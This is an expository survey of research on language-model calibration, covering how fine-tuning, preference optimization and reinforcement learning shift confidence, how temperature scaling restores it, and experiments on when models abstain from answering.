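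Nakkiran and colleagues explain the results by extending the rescaling argument for base models. If a model is 70 percent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 percent of them, it could lower its log-loss by giving its favoured answer less probability. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower the loss. To make the adjustment, however, the model must predict its confidence in its answer before it writes the first word. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France but not for a problem that takes a page of working.

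The rest of the explanation is a conjecture with some experimental support. The researchers added a small set of weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to predict the distribution of each model's own final answers from the question alone. Models that predicted this distribution more accurately had lower calibration error.

This measurement is closer to generative calibration than the GPT-4 charts are, because it concerns the probability that a model generates a given meaning, in any wording. But it covers only the most frequent answer, and it compares that answer with the truth on a test set, not with the frequency of statements in the training text. For an unknown birthday, it would leave out nearly all the wrong dates that the theorem counts. It would also make a model that guesses dates uniformly at random look slightly overconfident, because fifty random dates contain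 a repeat about 97 percent of the time. The most frequent date then gets a confidence of at least 4 percent, although its chance of being right is 0.3 percent.

### Training methods compared on the same starting model

Supervised fine-tuning minimises log-loss, as pretraining does, so it should harm calibration less than reinforcement learning if log-loss is what keeps a model calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and one trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. DPO used new training data as well as a new objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

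*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with identical data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two methods made calibration worse. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment measures the effect of further training rather than the whole change from base model to assistant.

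Supervised fine-tuning can worsen calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that take both images and text, and found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning. On one benchmark, LLaVA-7B's ECE rose from 0.075 to 0.105, while Qwen-VL's stayed at about 0.07. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-7B's average confidence (64.5 percent) was close to its accuracy (63.6 percent), so it was overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

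The result can also depend on which confidence score is used. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well several scores rank a model's answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level and negative values are worse than chance. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, fine-tuning raised the value for average token probability from 0.06 to 0.35 but lowered the value for another score, BS Sums, from 0.09 to −0.24.

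### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) asked where in a chain of reasoning a model's confidence is informative. They trained three models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first imitated correct solutions by a larger model. The second was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies a target distribution for every token.

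The confidence score depends on how sharply peaked the model's next-token distribution is. Before the reasoning starts, the score can be used to estimate whether the model will solve the problem. After many attempts at the same problem, it can be used to help choose among the answers. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, only the most confident tenth of the attempts vote on the answer.

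| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident tenth vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Li and colleagues found that confidence in the model trained with reinforcement learning was least useful at the start of the reasoning and most useful at the end. Its right and wrong attempts had similar confidence at first and diverged once it had settled on an approach. The distilled model showed the reverse, and late in the reasoning it became more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones.

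The voting results are harder to interpret than the AUROC. Discarding nine tenths of the votes can lower accuracy even if confidence is merely uninformative. A comparison with a random tenth would have separated the effect of having fewer votes from the effect of selecting them by confidence. The gain for reinforcement learning is more convincing because it appeared despite the smaller number of votes.

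The study measures ranking rather than ECE, so it does not show whether any of the models was overconfident. It does show that the same training can make confidence less useful for one purpose and more useful for another, so the claim that post-training harms calibration is too broad.

### Rewards that favour confident answers

Post-training might reduce calibration because the reward favours confident answers, because training concentrates probability on fewer answers, or because the model abstains more, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

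If raters, or a reward model trained on their judgments, prefer an assured tone, a model can earn more by stating high confidence whatever its chance of being right. Changing the reward should then repair the damage. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested this with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and two variants with a corrected reward. These are results for Llama 3 8B with one of the variants, PPO-C:

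| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, with reasoning | Supervised only | 54.8% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| | PPO | 73.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| | PPO-C | 76.4% | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Common sense, direct answer | Supervised only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| | PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| | PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The corrected reward lowered ECE on both tests without reducing accuracy, which supports the explanation. But ordinary PPO had not raised ECE. On the mathematics problems, it lowered ECE from 0.44 to 0.26, apparently only because accuracy rose. For a model that is overconfident throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and that sum was 98 percent before PPO and nearly 100 percent after.

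On the common-sense questions, PPO-C cut the ECE by almost three quarters, while AUROC stayed at 0.58. The model's stated confidence was lower overall, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

A preference for confident language cannot be the only cause. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a standard reward that depended only on whether the answer was right, not on the stated confidence. The same sum of accuracy and ECE rose from about 93 percent in their base model to almost exactly 100 percent after training, on both the training task and the other question sets.

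### Sharpening

A reward for right answers encourages a model to put all its probability on the answer it considers likeliest, a change known as sharpening. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual RLHF objective, in which a KL penalty of strength β discourages the new model, π, from moving far from the starting model, π_ref:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

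The best solution is:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the average reward for answer y. Suppose a model faces many two-option questions that it cannot tell apart, and its favoured answer is right on 60 percent of them. The starting model gives that answer a probability of 60 percent, so it is calibrated. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the favoured answer earns 0.6 on average and the other earns 0.4. With β = 0.1, the odds on the favoured answer grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

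| Objective | Best probability for the favoured answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss (supervised fine-tuning) | 60% | 60% |
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 91.7% | 60% |
| DPO with β = 0.05 | 99.98% | 60% |
| Reward without a penalty | 100% | 60% |

The DPO row uses the β from *Know When You're Wrong*. That paper attributes the loss of calibration under DPO and reinforcement learning to reward exploitation, but in this example overconfidence is optimal even when the reward is accurate. Real training stops before it reaches these optima, so the percentages indicate the direction in which training pushes the model, but not how far it moves.

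Sharpening also raises accuracy without adding knowledge. When the model samples its answers, its accuracy rises from 52 percent before training to 58 percent after training with β = 0.1. This gain requires the model to start with one answer more probable than the others. For an unknown birthday, every date has the same average reward, so the formula leaves the dates equally probable. Sharpening can therefore reduce errors about partly known facts, but not about the unseen facts that produce the bound.

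Experiments with repeated sampling support the sharpening account. *Echo Chamber* (2025) applied PPO to small models trained on mathematics and drew 64 answers per problem. The accuracy of the majority answer rose by 5 to 10 percent, but the share of problems with at least one right answer among the 64 did not improve. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also found little gain for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where reinforcement learning raised the share of problems with at least one right answer only from 85 to 86 percent.

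Sharpening alone would not change the majority answer, so training must also have moved some probability from wrong answers that the model favoured to right answers that it already produced occasionally. Neither experiment measured calibration, so the inference from concentrated output to overconfidence relies on the arithmetic above and on the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in post-trained models.

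### Abstention

In the theory, a model that replaces guesses with IDK necessarily loses generative calibration. Most measured losses of calibration cannot have this cause. GPT-4 had no IDK option in the MMLU test. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the DPO model's calibration got worse even though its training discouraged it from giving no answer. For trivia and mathematics questions, the rejected response in each training pair was an empty string.

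Where researchers did train abstention, ECE could fall along with errors, as it did with CalibraRL.

Abstention can change a model's measured expected calibration error (ECE) without changing its confidence in any answer. Suppose a model's confidence is off by 5 percentage points on half of the questions and by 25 points on the other half, for an ECE of 0.15. Abstaining on the second half lowers the ECE of the remaining answers to 0.05, while abstaining on the first half raises it to 0.25. A perfectly calibrated model that abstains below a confidence threshold keeps an ECE of zero.

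When measurements are based on sampled meanings, a cautious assistant can look badly overconfident if the examiner counts abstentions as answers. If 40 of 50 samples are "I don't know", for example, the model appears to be 80 percent confident in an answer that never matches the reference. Studies that compare base models with assistants should therefore report how often each model abstains and how they count those responses.

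### Why a rise in ECE does not explain a fall in hallucination

Post-training changes many things at once, so the same training run can lower hallucination and raise ECE through separate mechanisms. GPT-4's hallucination rate and ECE were also measured on different questions. Kalai and Vempala mention that OpenAI reported a larger reduction in closed-domain hallucinations, where a model contradicts a document it has been given, than in open-domain ones. They see no statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, because a system could check its text against the document. By their account, then, the kind of hallucination that fell most can be reduced without worsening calibration.

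The gains on TruthfulQA have a different explanation. People often repeat misconceptions, so a model that matches its training text repeats them too. When a model learns to reject a misconception, it departs from the frequencies in that text, which lowers its generative calibration. It may still become more accurate about its own chances of being right.

To show that lower hallucination causes a loss of confidence calibration, an experiment would have to vary the hallucination rate and hold the rest of the training fixed. A simpler check is to recalibrate the model after training and see whether the hallucinations return. In the two-option example, a developer can keep the trained model's favoured answer but report 60 percent confidence instead of 91.7 percent. The error rate stays at 40 percent if the model always gives that answer, and the ECE returns to zero.

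Correcting the model's reported confidence adds no errors in this example. If the developer instead changes how the model generates answers, so that it again produces the favourite only 60 percent of the time, the error rate rises to 48 percent.

### What temperature scaling recovers

Temperature scaling is the most common way to correct miscalibration. A developer collects questions with known answers, finds the temperature T at which the model's probabilities best match its accuracy, and uses T only to calculate confidence. Because T adjusts every probability in the same way, the most probable option stays the same.

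If adjusting the temperature restores calibration, the model's probabilities were on the wrong scale but still contained information about how likely its answers were to be right. In the RLHF example with β = 0.1, answers that are right 60, 80 and 95 percent of the time receive probabilities of 91.7, 99.94 and 99.999 percent. Applying a temperature of 5.5, which means dividing the log-probabilities by 5.5 and renormalizing, gives about 61, 79 and 90 percent. In the DPO example, a temperature of 21 would recover the original confidence exactly.

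The recovery depends on access to exact probabilities. An examiner who drew 50 answers at temperature 1 would nearly always see 50 identical answers, whether the answer's probability was 99.94 or 99.999 percent, and so could not tell which answer was safer.

A developer could get a low ECE after recalibration by replacing every confidence with the model's average accuracy, so a low ECE alone does not prove that information survived. Proof also requires evidence that the corrected confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

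*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7 percent of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7 percent. After a correction fitted to labelled examples, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) never exceeded 4.8 percent on any benchmark, and the average ECE across models was below 5 percent on most benchmarks. Rejecting questions whose corrected confidence fell below a chosen threshold also kept the error rate on the rest roughly at the requested level. The raw confidences were therefore badly scaled but still carried considerable information about which answers were correct.

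Corrected confidence may still lack some information. A correction that uses only the raw confidence cannot rank the questions on which that confidence is exactly 1.0, which are almost half of the questions for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI does not offer the base versions of these models, so outsiders cannot measure how much information post-training removed.

One signal can retain information that another lacks. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 stated in words were substantially better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, even after temperature scaling. On MATH500, the largest benchmark used by Li and colleagues, the model trained by reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.26 before reasoning. Reversing the signal would give 0.74, well above the starting model's 0.61. Temperature scaling cannot correct a reversed signal, and a developer would need labelled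 examples to discover the reversal.

### Restoring calibration by further training

A developer can also retrain the model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* adds a calibration objective to fine-tuning after RLHF or DPO. Among the models it tested, those trained with DPO were the worst calibrated, and both temperature scaling and the new fine-tuning improved their calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored calibration, as the theory about log-loss predicts.

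*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) presents a more elaborate method, CALM, and compares it with calibration-aware fine-tuning under a similar tuning budget. The tests use four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions (2,000 for training, 1,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing). The researchers chose these models because they were notably poorly calibrated after RLHF or DPO, so the results don't show how common such damage is. RLCR and the related rewards compared in *CALIBER* (2026) train for calibration during reinforcement learning, so that less repair is needed later.

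These methods restore confidence calibration. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) studies something closer to generative calibration. Fine-tuning 12 models on artificial mathematical distributions made them better at producing random outputs with the right frequencies, and the improvement carried over to new distributions and to ordinary language. The paper calls for versions of the training that take retention into account, which suggests that the training can weaken some of a model's other abilities.

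Sampling correctly from a requested distribution is harmless, but retraining an assistant to match its pretraining text on birthdays again would bring back the fabrications that the theorem requires.

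## Tests of whether models abstain when they are unsure

Accurate confidence reduces errors only if a model acts on it. Researchers test whether models do this by letting them decline questions and checking which ones they decline.

### Accuracy and errors on the same questions

In its 2025 summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA. The table shows OpenAI's figures alongside those in the *Nature* article for a similar pair. The last column is calculated from the others.

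| Model | Right answers | Overall error rate | IDK | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (OpenAI, 2025) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini (*Nature*) | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini (*Nature*) | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |

In both comparisons, o4-mini has the higher accuracy but makes more errors, 2.9 times as many in OpenAI's figures and 3.7 times as many in the *Nature* article's. Most of the gap in errors comes from how often the models answer. If o4-mini had abstained at random until it answered 48 percent of the questions in OpenAI's comparison, it would have been wrong on 36 percent of all questions, compared with 26 percent for the newer model.

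GPT-5-mini also chose well which questions to decline, although more than half of the answers it chose to give were wrong. When the prompt asked for a best guess, its accuracy rose only to 21.8 percent. If its other answers stayed the same, it guessed right on about 9 percent of the questions it had declined, compared with 43 percent of those it had chosen to answer.

A single instruction can change which of two models ranks higher. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about little-known subjects. They asked each question first without further instructions, then with an instruction to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The table shows their results, converted to shares of all questions.

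| Model | Instruction | Coverage | Right answers | Overall error rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | None | 97% | 45% | 52% | 53% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | None | 99.9% | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | IDK when uncertain | 29% | 23% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | IDK when uncertain | 70% | 48% | 23% | 33% |

Without the instruction, Gemini gives more right answers and makes fewer errors than GPT-5 mini. With it, Gemini still gives more right answers, but GPT-5 mini makes far fewer errors. GPT-5 mini then scores higher if the penalty for each error is more than about 1.5 points, and Gemini does if it is less. Given the same instruction, Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, declined to answer 99.8 percent of the questions.

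### Whether abstention follows a stated target

A behaviorally calibrated model's coverage should fall or stay the same as the confidence target in the prompt rises. If the model declines a question at a target of 50 percent, it should also decline that question at 90 percent. Abstaining often is not enough to make a model behaviorally calibrated.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked both requirements on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. The prompts used the *Nature* article's scoring rule, in which an abstention earns t points. Some prompts also contained a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

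| Prompt | No rule | Target 50% | Target 75% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reply line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The reply line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every target. When the target rose from 50 to 90 percent, abstention fell by 5.5 points without the reply line and by 0.8 points with it.

Individual decisions were inconsistent too. Without the reply line, the models declined an average of 13.5 percent of questions at one target but answered them at a higher one, and one model did this for 40 percent. No policy that compares a fixed estimate of the chance of being right with the target can produce this pattern. Moon acknowledges that the stated target might have changed the model's estimate, or that the decisions might be noisy.

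The flat line at just over 90 percent is harder to interpret. A model that put its chance of being right below 50 percent on nearly every question should decline nearly everything at all three targets. But such low estimates would be too pessimistic. Moon asked each model whether its best guess was correct, recalibrated the probability it gave to "true", and showed the guess only if the recalibrated probability exceeded the target. The results are averages over the 12 versions of the models on the same questions.

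| Target | Reply line: coverage | Accuracy of answers | Outside rule: coverage | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At a target of 50 percent, almost half the questions were worth answering under the outside rule. The models therefore had usable information about their chances of answering correctly but did not apply the target to it. When Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, the outside rule was not clearly better at choosing which questions to answer. Its advantage at the lowest target came mostly from answering more questions.

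The outside rule depends on suitable calibration data. For the table, Moon fitted it using answer keys for questions from the same sources. A rule fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA answered 29 percent of questions at a target of 75 percent and scored lower than abstaining on every question would have.

### Giving the model its chance of being right

A model might ignore the target because it cannot estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. To remove that difficulty, Moon showed the models a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 70 percent, a model should give the answer when the target is 50 percent and abstain when the target is 90 percent.

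Moon's measure of responsiveness is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the target. The small models averaged 0.182 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question, but including a real question and answer lowered the average to 0.037. Some of these models' responses also depended about as much on their own assessment of the candidate answer as on the stated probability, so the test did not fully isolate their use of the target.

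Two larger models were better at applying the rule to supplied probabilities. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.31. But when they had to answer questions themselves, with the reply line in the prompt, raising the target from 50 to 90 percent increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

The results might not extend to leading models. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75 and 90 percent all four scored lower than a model that always abstains. They still gave too many answers that were unlikely to be right.

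### Payoffs and principles in the prompt

Zong and colleagues tried to improve models' decisions about when to abstain by lengthening the prompt, without any training. Their method, I-CALM, asks the model for a confidence score, states the points for each outcome, and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned 0.4.

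With α points for a right answer, a loss of β for an error and γ points for IDK, answering has the higher expected score when:

p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

For the payoffs in the test, the threshold is 70 percent.

To measure how well the model abstained, Zong and colleagues asked it for a best guess whenever it declined to answer. They could then score abstention as the share of would-be errors the model withheld minus the share of would-be right answers it withheld. A model that withheld every error and no right answers would score 1, and one that abstained at random would score about 0. GPT-5 mini with the simple IDK instruction withheld 88 percent of its errors and 53 percent of its right answers, for a score of about 0.35.

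Averaged over three models, I-CALM scored 28.7 percent higher on this measure than the best alternative with the same coverage. GPT-5 mini was an exception. At 56 percent coverage, I-CALM scored 0.44, while showing the 56 percent of answers with the highest stated confidence scored 0.48. I-CALM did improve the model's confidence calibration, lowering its ECE from 0.17 to 0.10.

The announced payoffs allow a stricter test. GPT-5 mini under I-CALM was right on 64.5 percent of the questions it answered, below the 70 percent that would justify answering. It earned an average of 0.34 points per question, but would have earned 0.40 by answering IDK to every question. With the simple IDK instruction, it would have earned 0.45 under the same payoffs, despite much lower coverage. Zong and colleagues reasonably consider that coverage too cautious for many uses, but a developer who agrees should announce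 a smaller reward for IDK.

They also tested other payoffs and found that the reward for abstaining affected selective answering more than any other part of the prompt. That fits their framework, but it does not prove that the model calculated a threshold. Near these payoffs, the threshold is more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty. Raising the reward by 0.2 points moves the threshold from 70 to 80 percent, while raising the penalty by 0.2 moves it only to 73 percent.

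Moon suggests another way to reconcile these results with the small models' flat abstention rates. A model may respond to whether abstaining earns a reward but hardly to the size of the reward, in which case the stated reward would work like permission to abstain.

### Abstention as a response to wording

Other experiments also suggest that the way a prompt offers abstention strongly affects how models respond. Zipeng Ling and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that wording can cause abstentions that have little to do with what the model knows. According to Moon's summary, adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated abstention. Genuine uncertainty may also contribute, as the title indicates, and a single abstention rate cannot separate the two causes.

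Moon found that wording strongly affected abstention at a fixed target of 75 percent. The abstention rate was 35 percent with one paraphrase of the rule and 10 percent with another. It was 55 percent when the prompt gave no target but permitted the model to say "I don't know". Asking for short replies instead lowered abstention to 9 percent, so restricting the format does not always make models more cautious.

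Training did not remove this sensitivity. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow targets, but at a target of 75 percent it answered only 1 percent of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised that share to more than 90 percent.

Models often leave a question unanswered without saying so, so the measured abstention rate can depend as much on how abstentions are counted as on the prompt. For one reasoning model, a grader that judged the whole reply counted 20 percent of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an explicit abstention in the first sentence counted 1 percent.

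### Predicting abstention from confidence

Abstention may still be related to confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, measured confidence before the model could abstain.

Researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first had to choose one, and they recorded the probability it gave its choice, corrected by temperature scaling. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining.

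| GPT-4o | Coverage | Right answers | Overall error rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 100% | 63.7% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| With the option to abstain | 43.4% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 30.9% |

The earlier confidence predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline. Its effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77 percent. The shift from abstaining to answering was gradual, however, and confidence alone scored only 0.11 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction.

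GPT-4o also chose poorly which questions to answer. It gave wrong answers on 13.4 percent of all questions, compared with the 15.8 percent expected if it had answered the same number chosen at random. On a separate set of similar questions, its corrected confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If that held here, answering only the 43 percent of questions with the highest confidence would have produced far fewer errors than GPT-4o made.

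The instructions may explain part of this. They said that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and told the model to choose the fifth option if none was clearly correct. GPT-4o may therefore have abstained because it treated the options as faulty, not because it was unsure which one to choose.

In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a stated confidence, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o abstained more as the target rose, unlike the small models in Moon's experiments, but it did not apply the target as stated. The researchers fitted a formula for the target at which it would be equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, it is:

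target = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

GPT-4o should answer at every target below 80 percent when its confidence is 80 percent, but according to the formula, it abstains half the time at a target of 46 percent. Moon points out that it declined 47 percent of the questions even at a target of 10 percent.

The bias varied among the other models, with multipliers ranging from 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B to 1.80 for GPT-4o. A model that gave its confidence and the target equal weight would have a multiplier of 1. Gemma hardly abstained with GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a target of 100 percent. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions when free to choose. The finding that confidence guides abstention in all four remaining models therefore applies to models and prompts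 that the researchers selected partly because they produced abstention.

### Changing confidence inside a model

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else, such as the wording of a question, affects both. To test whether confidence itself affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text, and later layers use them.

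The researchers recorded Gemma's activations just before it chose an option. They averaged the activations for 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracted the average for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Because all 50 answers were correct, the difference did not simply reflect right and wrong answers. Adding this difference to the model's activations should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident.

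They then tried this on 500 other questions:

| Change to activations | Coverage | Right answers | Overall error rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 33.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 40.8% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 93.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 46.3% |

Gemma abstained on 28 percent of questions without the intervention. The intervention raised this to 66.5 percent in one direction and lowered it to 7 percent in the other, which is strong evidence that these activations affect whether the model answers.

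The intervention did much less to improve which questions Gemma answered. At the highest confidence setting, Gemma answered about 60 more questions in every hundred than at the lowest, and got about half of those right. Reducing its confidence therefore removed roughly one right answer for each error it prevented, which helps only if avoiding an error matters more than getting an answer right.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26 percent to a change in how the model uses its confidence. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because such a shift is nearly the same as a change in the decision. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than any of the four real answers.

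The intervention is also hard to interpret because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The resulting change to the activations could represent the model's belief about whether it is right, a general willingness to answer, or both. Confidence measured without the abstention option predicted Gemma's later abstentions, which supports the first interpretation, but the intervention's results are consistent with all three.

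The corrected probability of the chosen option and the confidence the model stated when shown its own answer each helped to predict abstention. The two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse than the corrected probability at identifying right answers, yet it improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. A model's decision to abstain can therefore depend on a signal that is a relatively poor guide to whether it is right. In Gemma, even the activations before the answer distinguished right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59).

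### Parts of the model that favour answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that produce the decision to answer or abstain. They examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

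They measured whether each model favored answering or abstaining just before the first word of its reply. They subtracted the score of the most likely word to begin an abstention, such as the first word of "Don't know", from the score of the most likely word to begin an answer. A positive difference means that the model favors answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases.

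This preference predicted whether a question was answerable, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models still preferred to answer 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each attention head, which carries information between positions in the text, and to each block that processes positions separately. A gate could let a part's output through or shut it off. The researchers trained the gates to increase the model's preference for answering when a question was answerable and to reduce it when the question was not. They then added pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, to close them. The parts whose gates did not move with the pressure formed the Commit-Abstain Circuit, about 5 percent of the parts in a typical model.

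The parts that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often fabricate because the later parts are too weak to reverse a preference for answering that has already built up. Two interventions tested this account.

In one, they amplified each group by a factor of up to three:

| Intervention | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
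|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify parts that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify parts that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each group had the expected effect, but reducing one kind of mistake increased the other by about as much. At much higher amplification, the group that favours answering nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions. The group that favours abstaining could not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions even when the researchers multiplied its output by 1,000, which fits the claim that it is weaker.

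The other intervention, removing parts, gave less clear results. Removing those that favoured abstaining made models answer in 17.1 percent of the cases where they had abstained, as expected. Removing those that favoured answering made them answer in 31.7 percent of such cases, although the label implies that they would abstain more. Removing them also reduced the AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random parts. The label "favouring answers" is therefore incomplete, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these parts help the model tell the two kinds of question apart.

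Feeding the outputs of the circuit's parts to a small neural network worked better than amplifying the circuit. The network decided correctly whether to answer 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for the models' own preference, and mistaken abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. The same kind of network did no better than the original models when it used an equal number of random parts, so the circuit contained information that the models' own decisions did not fully use.

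This evidence bears only indirectly on the calibration bounds, which concern questions that have an answer the model never saw. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their study. Because a question about a real person's birthday has an answer, their scoring counts inventing a date as the right decision and saying IDK as a mistake. A developer would need to retrain and retest the network, with labels for whether the model knows the answer, before using it against such fabrication.

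### Abstention rates, selection and calibration

Several of these tests measured what a model would answer if it could not abstain, so its abstention rate can be compared directly with its selection of questions to abstain on. The calculation in the first two rows compares totals and assumes that the model would give the same answers under both prompts.

| Model and test | Abstention rate | Would-be errors withheld | Would-be right answers withheld | Difference |
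|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 63% | 73% | 27% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, multiple-choice SimpleQA | 57% | 63% | 53% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA, IDK instruction | 71% | 88% | 53% | 0.35 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, PopQA, IDK instruction | 30% | 47% | 16% | 0.31 |

The table shows that a model's abstention rate indicates little about how well it selects which questions to abstain on. GPT-4o abstained almost as often as GPT-5 mini, but its abstentions were close to random. Gemini abstained less than half as often as GPT-5 mini on PopQA and selected almost as well. The table does not rank the models, because the questions and prompts differ.

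Confidence calibration is also not a reliable guide to how well models decide when to abstain. Moon followed four small open models through post-training. When training moved from imitation to learning from preferences, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four, by about 9 percentage points on average, while their scores under the stated rule improved.

None of the tests measures generative calibration. Researchers can count errors and abstentions with an answer key, but to estimate delta they also need to know how often the same questions are answered or declined in the training distribution. GPT-5-mini's 63 percent abstention rate on SimpleQA could occur with a large or small delta, depending on that distribution. The training text of the OLMo models in Moon's study is public, so researchers could estimate delta before and after post-training and compare its change with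 the change in errors.
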